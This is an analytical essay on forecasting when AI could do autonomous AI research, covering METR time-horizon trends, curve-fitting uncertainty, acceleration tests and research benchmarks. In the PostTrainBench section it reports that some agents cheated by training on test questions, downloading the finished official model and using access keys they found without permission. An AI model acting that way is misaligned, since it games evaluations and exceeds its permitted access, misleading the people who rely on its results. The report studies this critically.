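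In May 2026 METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, with an estimate of at least 16 hours and a 95% interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. It also warned that any measurement above 16 hours was unreliable with the tasks it had. The chart couldn't show whether Mythos was much better than Opus 4.6 or only slightly better.

Longer tasks would help, but someone has to time people doing them. METR had human times for only five of the 31 long tasks in the January collection. A typical task gets about four human attempts. At that rate, 30 month-long tasks would take ten person-years of skilled work, even if every attempt succeeded.

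The November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), is an attempt to raise this ceiling. It adds more open-ended work and tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). No program can score open-ended work, so when METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, its own researchers had to judge the results. Expert judgement is slower than a scoring program, and experts can disagree.

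### From 12 hours to a working month

Kwa and colleagues took one working month, or 167 hours, as a milestone. Extending their trend line in 2025, they expected models to reach it in 2030. The same calculation from Opus 4.6 gives an earlier date. Getting from 12 hours to 167 takes log₂(167/12) = 3.8 doublings, so:

- at 7 months per doubling, it takes about 27 months, until May 2028;
- at 131 days, about 16 months, until June 2027;
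- at 3.6 months, about 14 months, until April 2027.

The starting point, Opus 4.6's time horizon, is as uncertain as the doubling time. If the true horizon was 66 hours, the top of METR's interval, only 1.3 doublings remained, which would take 6 months at 131 days each. If it was 5.3 hours, 5 doublings remained, which would take 21 months.

A forecaster can also start from the November 2026 horizon of 40 hours, or one working week, which is 2.1 doublings short of a month. She would then expect a one-month horizon between June 2027 and January 2028, depending on which of the three doubling times she uses. However, the November figure comes from a new set of tasks, so it may not be on quite the same scale as the 12-hour figure.

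All these dates assume that the doubling time stays constant up to 167 hours. The 12-hour estimate came from tasks of at most 30 hours, so more than two of the 3.8 doublings are beyond the length of any task METR had tested.

### How much the measurement error matters

METR's calculation treats the time a human needs for each task as exact, though that figure may rest on a few attempts or a guess. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), by the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler, repeats the analysis with that uncertainty included. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version, but the horizons themselves were much less stable. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between one person and another would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3, and accounting for failed human attempts raised them by 28–47%.

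Doubling times are less affected because multiplying every horizon by the same number moves the whole line up or down on a logarithmic chart without changing its slope. A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, so at 131 days per doubling it moves the forecast date for a one-month horizon by only about five months.

Errors that grow with the length of the task are more serious, because they change the slope of the trend. METR may have given harder tasks to stronger people, who would finish sooner than a typical professional, and ErnestScribbler could not test for this. If so, the long tasks would take a typical professional longer than METR recorded, and horizons would be growing faster than METR reports. But most of the longest tasks have only estimated times, and if those estimates are too high, recent growth is slower than it appears. A METR researcher raised this concern about the apparent acceleration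 of 2025.

In a March 2026 note, METR examined how its choice of curve affected its estimates for Opus 4.6. The logistic curve predicts near-certain success on very short tasks, so a few careless failures there make the fitted curve much flatter. A flatter curve reaches 50% success at a longer task length, where there are few results to constrain it. When METR changed the results so that the model passed every task under 15 minutes, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better than the real ones. Its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours.

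A handful of tasks can have a similar effect. When METR left out the publicly available tasks, Opus 4.6's estimate dropped from 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because the model had done so well on a few public machine-learning problems. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them. An earlier model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, solved none of the tasks between two and four hours long, but *How to game the METR plot* points out that there were only six, most of them hacking contests. A company could raise its score by training on such contests without making its models any better at research.

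METR's note also considers random error in the estimates of how long tasks take humans. About 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of 3 of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of 4. The tasks with the longest estimated times tend to be ones whose times are too high by chance, which inflates the horizons of the best models. Correcting for this might lower Opus 4.6's horizon by 25–40%, but METR is very unsure of the size of the effect.

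Nguyen and Fithian questioned a more basic assumption of METR's curve, that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. They replaced the straight line with a spline, a flexible curve, and fitted it to data from 26 models. They found that difficulty for AI was almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

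The flat stretch mainly affects models from around the time of GPT-4. For the strongest models, the old and new curves nearly coincide, and Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential trend. They also estimated each model's ability directly, without converting it into human time, and after rescaling, the results matched METR's chart almost exactly. METR's line seems to track the growth in model ability well, even where "minutes of human work" describes that ability poorly. But nobody knows how ability relates to human time beyond 30 hours. If there is another flat stretch between a week and a month, models could cross it quickly without improving much. If the curve is steep there, the next two doublings could take far longer than the last two.

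### What horizon would amount to autonomous research

A one-month horizon would mean that a model completes about half of month-long tasks of the kind METR uses. Whether the model could also do a month of AI research depends on how similar that research is to METR's tasks, and METR lists large differences between the two.

METR's tasks are self-contained, so a person or model can start with no context beyond the instructions. A researcher in the middle of a project relies on earlier conversations, failed experiments and familiarity with the code. METR therefore suggests thinking of a two-hour task as one that would take a new hire or freelancer two hours. An experienced employee would finish sooner, so a model with an eight-hour horizon can't necessarily do what that employee does in a day.

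Projects that last for months usually involve other people. In a January 2026 piece for METR, Thomas Kwa, the original paper's lead author, considered what a three-year horizon would mean. The model might be able to replace someone who gets regular feedback from a manager for three years, or it might be able to do the whole job alone. Kwa says there is no right answer, because METR has no tasks in which a model and a human exchange messages during the work. The difference is crucial for autonomous successor development, where any feedback would have to come from other AI systems.

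Tasks that a program can score also suit the way companies train models. In reinforcement learning, a model practises on problems and gets a reward for each correct answer, which works best when a computer can do the checking. Companies do a lot of this training, and Kwa thinks it is hard to build an automatically scored test that doesn't overstate how well models do on real work. Models do worse on METR's messier tasks, and their results drop substantially when people judge the work as a whole.

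The November results support this. The models could finish about half of the week-long tasks with checkable answers. But METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed tests useful, according to Newsroom America, and the models were worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. Designing a test that reveals something new about an AI system is an ordinary part of AI research.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) reports an even wider gap, based on records of work inside AI companies. It compares horizons on real tasks at OpenAI and Google with those that METR's trend would predict for the same models. At 80% reliability, the predicted horizon was 33 times as long as the real one at OpenAI and 41 times as long at Google. OpenAI's real horizon at the start of September 2026 works out at about 12 minutes. Naam also found that it grew much more slowly between June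 and October than the trend implied.

Naam's ratios probably exaggerate the gap. He did not have METR measurements for these models, so he inferred their horizons from scores on a capabilities index. An 80% horizon is also very sensitive to tasks that models fail for reasons other than length. If a fifth of the requests inside a company are impossible as stated, even a perfect model can't get above 80% on tasks of any length. Naam discusses this objection. Still, METR's own caveats suggest a gap in this direction, and a forecaster who treats the chart as a measure of everyday research work will overestimate how much of that work AI can do and how soon.

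Reliability matters most when one step depends on another. If a project needs ten tasks in a row and each has an independent 50% chance of success, the whole project succeeds about once in a thousand attempts. At 98% per task, it succeeds about 82% of the time. Kwa says some tasks are worth automating only at 98% reliability or more, but METR can't measure horizons at such levels. He estimates that METR would need around 300 varied tasks in each range of task lengths to measure a 99% horizon, more than the whole January collection contains.

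Retrying a task helps less than it would if attempts were independent. Five independent attempts, each with a 50% chance of success, would produce at least one success 97% of the time. But on tasks close to GPT-5's horizon, the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Even with unlimited attempts and a perfect way of recognising success, it would solve only about two-thirds of them. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across all 26 models. In 83% of cases, a model's attempts at a task all succeeded or all failed, compared with the 60% they would expect if attempts were independent.

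Research may also require a shorter horizon than the length of a research project suggests. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. If AI development consists largely of small experiments and repairs, as Clark's account suggests, many agents with week-long horizons could do much of it in parallel. A person or an AI system would still have to choose the experiments and interpret the results. METR's tasks test those skills much less than they test programming, so the trend is better evidence about when companies will reach AC than about when they will reach SAR.

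No particular task horizon marks the arrival of autonomous research, so forecasters have to choose a threshold. Their choice has a large effect on the forecast date. Raising the threshold from a working month to a working year, about 2,000 hours, adds 3.6 doublings, which delays the forecast by 13 months if horizons double every 3.6 months and by 25 months if they double every 7 months.

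## Extrapolating from a short series of data

A line can fit past data very closely and still forecast badly. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, note that METR's original trend had an R² of 0.98, meaning that release dates accounted for 98% of the variation in the logarithm of models' time horizons. In January 2026 Cotra extended the long-run trend to the end of the year and got a little under 20 hours. She raised her median to 24 hours in case progress had sped up, and gave anything above about 40 hours a one-in-five chance. Within two months she thought this forecast was much too conservative, and by November METR estimated the time horizons of recent models at around 40 hours.

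R² measures how closely a line fits the points used to draw it. A high value is easy to get when the data cover a wide range. Horizons had risen from a few seconds to about an hour, so a model's horizon could be a third off the line and hardly change R². Adding parameters to a curve also brings it closer to the points, until it passes through all of them and mostly fits noise.

A forecast can be wrong because the measurements are noisy, the slope is off, the curve has the wrong shape, or the causes of the trend change. A close fit gives some reassurance about noise and slope, but none about the curve's shape or the trend's causes.

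### Noise in the points and error in the slope

According to METR's March 2026 note, the choice of tasks is the largest source of noise and often moves a model's estimated horizon by a factor of 2 in either direction. Two other reasonable choices, using only private tasks and correcting for errors in the human times, together lower the estimate for Opus 4.6 from 12 hours to about 5 hours 20 minutes, which is barely inside METR's interval.

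An error in the first or last measurement changes the estimated trend more when the series is short. Suppose horizons seem to double four times in two years, or once every six months. If the last measurement is double the true value, horizons really doubled only three times, or once every eight months. Over six years with 12 apparent doublings, the same error would change the doubling time only from 6 months to about 6.5.

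Estimates from short periods do fluctuate in this way. Based on six models, METR's first report suggested that horizons had been doubling every three to five months since the start of 2024. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 185 days for 2024 and 135 days for 2025. By January 2026, METR's estimate for the period since 2024 was 89 days.

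Small differences in slope lead to large differences in a forecast over time. METR's 95% interval for the doubling time since 2023 runs from 107 to 161 days. Over two years, doubling every 107 days gives 113-fold growth, while doubling every 161 days gives 23-fold growth. These forecasts differ by a factor of about 5 after two years and about 24 after four.

### How fast forecast errors grow

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how such errors grow as a forecast reaches further ahead. They model the logarithm of a technology's cost as a random walk with drift, in which it changes each year by a fixed amount, the drift, plus a random shock with a permanent effect. A forecaster estimates the drift by averaging the yearly changes over the past m years, then projects it τ years beyond the latest value.

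Her error has two parts. One comes from the shocks still ahead, which add up to a variance of τ if a single year's shock has a variance of 1. The other comes from her estimate of the drift, which averages m past shocks and so has a variance of 1/m. Projecting that estimate τ years ahead multiplies its variance by τ². With K as the standard deviation of a single year's shock:

variance of the forecast error = K² × (τ + τ²/m)

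The last column below assumes that K is one doubling, so that a typical year's growth in time horizons is off by a factor of 2.

| Years of data (m) | Years ahead (τ) | τ + τ²/m | Typical error | Typical error if K is one doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 2.0 K | Factor of 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 12 | 3.5 K | Factor of 11 |
| 6 | 2 | 2.7 | 1.6 K | Factor of 3 |
| 6 | 4 | 6.7 | 2.6 K | Factor of 6 |

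If horizons double every 131 days, a fourfold difference in the horizon shifts a forecast date by about nine months, and an elevenfold difference by about 15 months.

One doubling may be too low a value for K. Farmer and Lafond found that faster trends tend to be noisier. Extending this relationship to METR's trend since 2023 gives a K of about two doublings, which squares every factor in the last column. That is a bold extrapolation, since METR's trend is more than twice as fast as any trend in their data.

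The forecaster also has to estimate K from the same few years, which raises the expected squared error by a factor of (m − 1)/(m − 3), where m is the number of yearly changes. With six changes, the factor is 1.67. With three or fewer, the expected squared error is not finite, because so few changes can look smooth by chance. A 95% interval for a forecast two years ahead extends about 4 times the estimated K on either side with six yearly changes, and 25 times with two.

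Frequent measurements fix only part of this problem. AI companies release many models a year, which gives a better estimate of K. But the average yearly change in a random walk depends only on the first and last values, because the values in between cancel out. So testing 20 models from the same two years gives little more information about the drift than testing only the oldest and newest, apart from averaging out some measurement error.

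Farmer and Lafond tested the formula on past technologies. They collected yearly costs for 66 technologies, from transistors and solar panels to beer, and kept the 53 whose costs had clearly fallen. For each past year, they estimated the drift from the previous five yearly changes and forecast costs up to 20 years ahead, making about 6,400 forecasts in all. The errors grew with τ much as the formula predicts, but the mean squared error was about double the predicted value because good and bad years tended to come in runs. Errors shrank as Farmer and Lafond lengthened the record to 16 years, so old data were still useful. At long range, progress was slightly slower than forecast.

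Farmer and Lafond's study is good evidence that trends in technology tend to persist, though it probably overstates how reliably they do. Farmer and Lafond chose the 53 technologies using their full records, and a forecaster at the time couldn't have known which costs would keep falling. Most of the costs also fell by less than 10% a year, whereas AI time horizons have been growing several-fold a year.

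### Curves that agree on the past

The formula assumes that the drift stays constant. Three invented curves illustrate how much depends on that assumption. In each, the horizon grows from 1 hour to 64 hours in two years. The first curve is exponential and doubles every four months. The second is superexponential, with a first doubling that takes 5.1 months and later doublings that each take 10% less time than the one before. The third is logistic and levels off at 128 hours.

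| Month | Exponential | Superexponential | Levelling off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 hour | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| 12 | 8 hours | 6 hours | 10 hours |
| 24 | 64 hours | 64 hours | 64 hours |
| 36 | 512 hours | 2,900 hours | 118 hours |
| 48 | 4,096 hours | 80 million hours | 127 hours |

During the first two years, the curves differ by less than a factor of 2, which is about the size of METR's usual error bars. Two years after that, one curve predicts tasks that take about three working weeks, and another predicts tasks that take longer than all of recorded history.

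METR's real data have the same problem. The reanalysis in *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* gives each AI model an ability and each task a difficulty, and lets tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. It then fits four curves to ability over time, using models up to GPT-5.2, which came out before Opus 4.6. The four were almost equally good at predicting results left out of the fit. Their average dates for reaching a given 50% horizon, with 95% intervals, were:

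| Curve for the logarithm of the horizon | One-month horizon | 125-year horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line (exponential growth) | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |
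| Levelling off | Almost never | Almost never |

Fitting a quadratic instead of a straight line moves the one-month date by 10 months and the 125-year date by two and a half years. The intervals are also too narrow, because the reanalysis treats the human times as exact. It also fits a curve that rises to infinity on a particular date, but the data hardly changed the range assumed for that date at the start. It concludes that "your priors rule here" when choosing between the curves.

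A METR researcher replied that the data go back to 2019 and the more exotic curves would fit the early years badly. The analyst refitted the curves with the older models included, and all four still fit about equally well. However, the longer series had a visible kink that none of the smooth curves fit well.

Ge and colleagues argued in February 2026 that growth might already be levelling off. They fitted a logistic curve to 15 record-setting models and found that its inflection point, where growth begins to slow, had passed on 6 June 2025. The curve's mean squared error was one-twelfth that of METR's line. The comparison is unfair, as they acknowledge, because METR fitted its line to the logarithms of the horizons, whereas they fitted their curve to the horizons themselves, which gives the last few models nearly all the weight.

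This curve fit the past data most closely, but newer models overtook it within three months. A logistic curve levels off at twice its height at the inflection point. GPT-5 came out two months after that point with a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, so the implied ceiling was below about five hours, or about seven using METR's later upward revision of GPT-5's horizon. The lower end of METR's interval for Mythos Preview is 8.5 hours, above either ceiling.

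Ge and colleagues also proposed a model that is harder to dismiss. It multiplies two S-shaped curves, one for an AI system's basic abilities and one for reasoning, which comes from training the system to work through a problem in many written steps before answering. As one source of progress runs out, another can take over, and the product looks exponential until the last source is exhausted. This model matched METR's exponential forecast until July 2026 and levelled off afterwards. METR's November update shows no sign of levelling off, and Newsroom America reports that progress on automatically checkable tasks is still exponential. But if exponential growth depends on new breakthroughs, past data can't show how long they will continue.

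### Epoch AI's test for acceleration

A fairer way to compare curves is to fit each one to only the earlier data and see which best predicts the later data. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) did this in April with eight curves. In the formulas below, y is a capability score or the logarithm of a time horizon, and t is time.

| Curve | Formula | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Single line | a + bt | Constant pace |
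| Reasoning split | Two separate lines | Reasoning models have their own level and slope |
| Piecewise line | One or two joined segments | The pace may change once, at a date the data choose |
| Log-augmented line | a + t(b + c ln t) | Very gradual acceleration |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | Steady acceleration |
| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 | Acceleration of adjustable strength |
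| Exponential | a + b·e^(ct) | The pace itself grows exponentially |
| Hyperbolic | a + b/(t₀ − t) | The score becomes infinite at a fixed date |

Epoch fitted these curves to four measures of capability. Starting with at least four or five data points, it fitted each curve, measured the errors over the next six months (a window chosen in advance), added one more observation and repeated the process. It then selected the curve with the lowest average error for each measure. To check how robust each result was, it dropped single observations or blocks of data and recorded which other curves could then have the lowest error.

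The ECI, METR's time horizons and an index of mathematics benchmarks all showed strong evidence that progress had accelerated rather than followed a single line from 2023. Across these three measures, separate lines for reasoning models and other models fitted best. Reasoning models started from a higher level and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. The fourth measure, an index from the machine-learning benchmark WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration, and a single line fitted it best.

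WeirdML gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and companies have not been training models to work that way. It also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so it may have missed a change. Still, the three measures that accelerated all lean towards programming and mathematics, so the result is weaker evidence about the parts of AI research that need judgement.

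Epoch's test did not settle the shape of the curve either. Several accelerating curves did about as well as the reasoning split on individual measures, and Epoch declined to name a precise growth rate. The test also looked only six months ahead, which is less than one and a half doublings at the pace METR has measured since 2023. A curve that predicts best over that period can still be badly wrong four years ahead.

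### Breakpoints and related models

Anyone who spots a bend in a chart and then tests whether the slope changed there will find changes too often. If a trend is steady, a test at one date chosen in advance will wrongly find a break 5% of the time at the usual threshold. Testing 20 dates would produce at least one false break 64% of the time if the tests were independent. Neighbouring dates share most of their data, so the real figure is lower, but still far above 5%.

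Statisticians deal with this by penalising curves for extra parameters, as Epoch did when it estimated the date of a breakpoint from the data. They can also take the breakpoint from an event outside the data. The release of the first reasoning model, OpenAI's o1-preview, in September 2024 is a natural candidate. But by 2026 people had already seen the charts bend around that time, so the same charts aren't fully independent evidence for the explanation. Several things also changed within a few months of each other: companies did more reinforcement learning, and models wrote out their reasoning and used more computation when answering.

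A break in a trend is most convincing when it persists in data that came out after it was proposed. METR suggested in March 2025 that progress had sped up in 2024, and results from later models supported this. But the apparent trend can depend on the measure. A commenter on *METR Time Horizons*, an essay about the January revision, looked at 80% horizons instead of 50% horizons and saw stagnation after GPT-4, a burst of growth, and then a return to the earlier slope.

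The forecast also depends on which models are included. Anthropic's capability scores have risen faster since late 2025. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that, judging only by public models, this could be a single jump with the release of Mythos, followed by a return to the old pace. When unreleased models are added, the acceleration looks lasting. A single jump brings every later milestone forward by the same amount, whereas a steeper slope brings distant milestones forward by more than near ones.

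All these tests have fewer independent data points than they appear to. Of the 15 record-setting models that Ge and colleagues used, 11 came from OpenAI, three from Anthropic and one from xAI. Some were versions of the same model, such as o1-preview and o1. Successive models also share code, training data and staff, and companies copy each other's methods. If one company finds a better way to train, the next five records may all reflect that one discovery.

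Shared errors can greatly reduce the value of extra observations. Averaging 15 measurements whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 is about as precise as averaging two independent ones. *Toy Models for Task-Horizon Scaling* (Ududec, 2025) found signs of shared errors in METR's data. Whole groups of models did better or worse than METR's curve predicted on the same tasks. Using instead a formula that treats a long task as a series of steps that must all succeed removed the grouping among models, but a similar pattern among tasks remained.

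Correlated errors can partly cancel out when models are compared. If two models attempt the same tasks, for example, an error in the human times affects both. This is why Kwa, in METR's January 2026 note on limitations, considers the differences between models somewhat more certain than the horizons themselves. Correlated errors are harmful when models of one generation share them and earlier models don't, because they then look just like a change in slope.

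### Why the trend might hold, speed up or slow down

If the data don't distinguish between the curves, forecasters have to choose based on what produces the trend. The main reason to trust a straight line on a log scale is that the trend has continued through large changes in how companies build AI. In early 2024, a forecaster could have predicted that horizons would keep growing exponentially without foreseeing reasoning models. Similarly, Farmer and Lafond forecast costs reasonably well without any information about the individual technologies. A straight line also has fewer parameters to get wrong.

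A forecaster who trusts the trend still has to choose between trends fitted to different periods. METR's doubling time of 196 days since 2019 implies 13-fold growth over the next two years, while its doubling time of 89 days since 2024 implies nearly 300-fold growth.

*The “Length” of “Horizons”* raises a different doubt about whether even a reliable line would predict the abilities people care about. It compares extrapolating the line to forecasting a moon landing from Paleolithic canoeing records. One commenter replied that a pattern can be useful without a theory behind it, as with the scaling laws that relate a model's size and training to its performance. That reply fairly defends using the line to forecast METR's own measure, but it doesn't show what horizon a system would need to invent a better training method.

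People who expect faster growth often argue that an AI system as capable as a human at everything could complete tasks of any length, given enough time, so its horizon would be infinite. An exponential curve never reaches infinity, so growth must become superexponential at some point before such a system arrives. Kwa calls this a good argument, but it doesn't establish when the change would happen, and it rests on the assumption that such a system will arrive. Someone who expects the system in 2060 could accept the argument and still predict ordinary exponential growth until the 2050s. Kwa notes that one setting for the timing of this change in the AI Futures Project's model can move AC from 2028 to 2050.

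A more direct reason to expect acceleration is that better AI speeds up the research that produces the next AI. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) describes this as a loop in which each generation improves capability by a constant factor. If each generation also takes less time to build than the last, growth is superexponential. But training runs and experiments take time, so each generation may have a minimum length. Once development reaches that minimum, growth becomes exponential again, at a much faster rate, and eventually levels off as it approaches any limit on capability. A superexponential curve could therefore be accurate for a few years and then give forecasts that are far too high. The acceleration of 2024 isn't strong evidence that the loop had begun, because the arrival of reasoning models explains it well enough.

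The case for a slowdown is that reasoning models sped up progress only temporarily. Reinforcement learning used to take up a small part of training, so companies could expand it quickly without spending much more overall. Once it takes up a large share of the computation, it can grow only as fast as the total. *METR Time Horizons* predicted on these grounds that doubling times would return to about seven months in 2026 or 2027. It estimated that two years of faster growth would still leave horizons about ten times as long as they would otherwise be. It also predicted that growth in total computation would slow after 2030, when continuing at the current pace would cost trillions of dollars.

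The essay said 2026 would provide substantial evidence, and so far that evidence goes against an early slowdown. METR's latest doubling time is 3.6 months, about the same as the essay's estimate for 2024 and 2025. A slowdown in 2027 is still possible, and faster research could become a new source of growth that hides the end of the boost from reinforcement learning.

### What would separate the curves, and when

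Starting from a horizon of 40 hours in November 2026, we can work out when the main possibilities would look different on METR's chart. In the accelerating case below, the first doubling takes 3.6 months, and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

| Assumption | November 2027 | May 2028 | November 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling time returns to 7 months | 130 hours | 240 hours | 430 hours |
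| Doubling time stays at 3.6 months | 400 hours | 1,300 hours | 4,100 hours |
| Each doubling is 10% quicker | 580 hours | 3,800 hours | 55,000 hours |

With error bars of a factor of 2, a forecaster would want the curves to be about a factor of 3 apart to distinguish them. A slowdown that starts now would exceed that gap by November 2027. Constant and accelerating growth would differ by only a factor of 1.4 then, and wouldn't be a factor of 3 apart until about May 2028, though stronger acceleration would be detectable sooner. Lifland and colleagues expect SAR in 2027. If they are right, forecasters may not be able to tell from the chart that growth was superexponential until after SAR has arrived.

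These dates also assume that METR can keep measuring longer horizons. To measure a 400-hour horizon reliably, it would need some tasks that take perhaps 800 hours, or nearly five working months each. Kinniment and colleagues already describe capabilities as "getting harder to measure" in the title of their November update.

Some useful evidence wouldn't require waiting for new models. METR could run older models on the November tasks, which would put several years of horizons on one scale and show how much of the recent growth comes from changing the test. Collecting more human completion times for the longest existing tasks would reduce the risk that guesswork about their length has distorted the trend. Epoch says it would like benchmarks from outside programming and mathematics that cover many generations of models, since these would show whether the acceleration is general.

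Knowing what share of training computation goes to reinforcement learning would help test the argument for a slowdown. If the share is already large and horizons are still doubling every 3.6 months, the boost from expanding it can't be the main reason for that pace. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic gave METR access to data on reinforcement learning and on computation in each part of training, but the published assessment is heavily redacted.

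## Tests and trials of AI on research work

METR's time horizons come mainly from programming tasks, so they are indirect evidence about AI research. Other tests cover parts of the research itself, such as reproducing a published result or improving a language model. In May 2026 Jack Clark used many of these results to argue that AI research without humans would probably be possible by the end of 2028.

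### Clark's argument from the parts

Clark began with engineering. AI systems could write nearly any program, and many of a researcher's tasks, such as cleaning data or launching experiments, take a person a few hours, which is less than the time horizons METR had already measured. Scores on more specialised skills had also risen fast. On CORE-Bench, where an AI system has to reproduce a paper's results from its code, the best score rose from about 21.5% in September 2024 to 95.5% in December 2025. On MLE-bench, a set of 75 machine-learning competitions, it rose from 16.9% in October 2024 to 64.4% in February 2026. An AI agent could also split a large project among several other agents and manage them. Clark concluded that AI could already automate "vast swatches, perhaps the entirety, of AI engineering".

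Clark doubted that AI could yet produce a radical new idea like the transformer, the design behind today's language models. But he considered such ideas rare and thought that an AI system could improve itself without them, through routine scaling and repairs. He also expected money to help. OpenAI was aiming for an "automated AI research intern" by September 2026, and a start-up called Recursive Superintelligence had just raised $500 million to automate AI research.

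Clark gave only 30% for 2027, against 60% or more by the end of 2028, because some creativity is needed. He didn't expect the event in 2026, so if 2027 also passes without it, his figures put the chance for 2028 at about 43% (30/70). He did not expect the odds to keep rising after that. If it hasn't happened by the end of 2028, he will conclude that current methods have a fundamental flaw and that people will have to invent something new to fix it. Patrika's *रिकर्सिव सेल्फ-इम्प्रूवमेंट* (2026), a Hindi news report from October, said Clark thinks AI could improve itself by 2027, which is consistent with either his old figure or a higher one.

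Clark lists evidence against his own view. One team tried a Google model on about 700 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, got 13 solutions and considered one of them interesting. Clark also thought that nothing in the past ten years had been as impressive as a famously original move that the Go program AlphaGo played in 2016. AI systems have since solved several famous open problems in mathematics, which weakens the mathematical part of his doubt. He also worries that mathematics and computer science may suit AI unusually well, and that concern still stands.

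No formula connects the test scores to the 60%. Clark accepts that every benchmark has flaws and relies on the overall pattern. That works if the flaws differ, because scores that are too high then offset scores that are too low. But most of these tests have a fixed goal and are scored automatically. If those features make AI systems look more capable than they are, using ten such tests instead of one will do little to reduce a forecaster's error.

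### Training a small language model

Clark considered PostTrainBench one of the harder tests. Post-training turns a raw language model, which only continues a text, into a useful assistant. According to Epoch AI's *PostTrainBench* page, an agent gets a small raw model, one H100 (a powerful AI chip) and ten hours to improve the model by any method, with no starter code or human help. The test uses four raw models and seven benchmarks. For each model, the human baseline is the assistant version made by the company that released the model.

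When *PostTrainBench* (2026) came out in March, the best agent averaged 23.2%, while the official versions of the raw models averaged 51.1%. By April the top agent score was 28%. *TrainExplorer* (2026), from November, has newer results for one of the raw models, Qwen3-4B. The best general-purpose agent it lists ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Benchmark | Agent's version | Official version |
|---|---|---|
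| Using software tools | 93.5% | 84.0% |
| School mathematics | 75.0% | 82.2% |
| Programming | 56.1% | 70.1% |
| Science questions | 30.5% | 33.3% |
| Health questions | 27.5% | 29.6% |
| Competition mathematics | 15.0% | 26.7% |
| Open-ended requests | 13.6% | 49.2% |
| Weighted average | 36.5% | 44.8% |

The raw model averaged 4.5%, so the agent gained 32 points over it, or 79% of the official team's 40-point gain. Clark's figure in the spring was about half, but it covered all four models together. The agent did worst on open-ended requests, which have no answer key. This may be a weakness of one system, since an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 scored 37.2% on those requests.

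Each side of the comparison had an advantage. The companies surely had more than ten hours and one chip, but they had to make a single model that was good at all kinds of tasks, while the agent could train a separate version for each benchmark. So even an agent that beat the official scores would not have shown that it could replace a company's team.

PostTrainBench tested agents without supervision, and some of them cheated. They trained on the test questions, downloaded the finished official model instead of training their own, or used access keys they had found to generate data without permission. A system that did this while building its successor could produce one that scored higher on tests but was no more capable.

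### Making training code faster

Anthropic tests each new Claude model by giving it code that trains a small language model and asking it to make the code run as fast as possible without breaking it. Claude Opus 4 achieved an average speedup of 2.9 times in May 2025. Opus 4.5 reached 16.5 times in November, Opus 4.6 reached 30 in February 2026, and Claude Mythos Preview reached 52 in April. Anthropic estimates that a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to reach a speedup of 4 times.

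The human figure is the time a person needs to achieve a fourfold speedup, not the most a person could achieve, so the 13-to-1 ratio between the speedups doesn't measure how much better Mythos was than a person. Speedups multiply, so Mythos's 52-fold speedup is equivalent to about 2.9 fourfold steps. If each step took equally long, a researcher would match it in 11 to 23 hours. She would probably need much longer, because the easiest improvements come first.

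METR (2026) proposes comparing people and agents by cost instead. Its "expenditure horizon" is the budget above which people become better value than AI. METR applied this measure to the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, and estimated that each further 1% improvement costs very roughly $2,500 in human labour. With a large budget, people may keep finding improvements after an agent has run out of them. The Decoder points out that the study covers only AI working alone, although researchers normally use it as a tool. This makes the study less informative about current research but more relevant to autonomous successor development.

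### TasteVal and the choice of experiments

All these tests mix two skills, writing code and deciding what to try. The second is part of research taste, the skill of choosing which experiments to run and drawing the right conclusions from them. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) isolates research taste by dividing the work between two agents. The Researcher, the model under test, describes an experiment in words. The Coder, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it and reports the results. The Researcher then plans the next experiment, and they continue until they have used 40 hours of computation on one H100 or 120 hours have passed.

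The eight tasks are secret, but Jaffe and Sherburn published another that they did not use. The Researcher must pick 500 million tokens (word fragments) of training text from about 5 billion tokens of unfiltered web pages in nine languages, so that a small model trained on them predicts good text as well as possible. It might start with equal amounts of each language, look at the results and then try filtering out spam.

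Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. The experts directed the same Coder under the same limits, without AI help in planning experiments or interpreting the results. The best attempt on each task became the baseline. To compare a model with it, Jaffe and Sherburn took the final score of whichever did worse and calculated:

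compute multiplier = computation the expert needed to reach that score / computation the model needed

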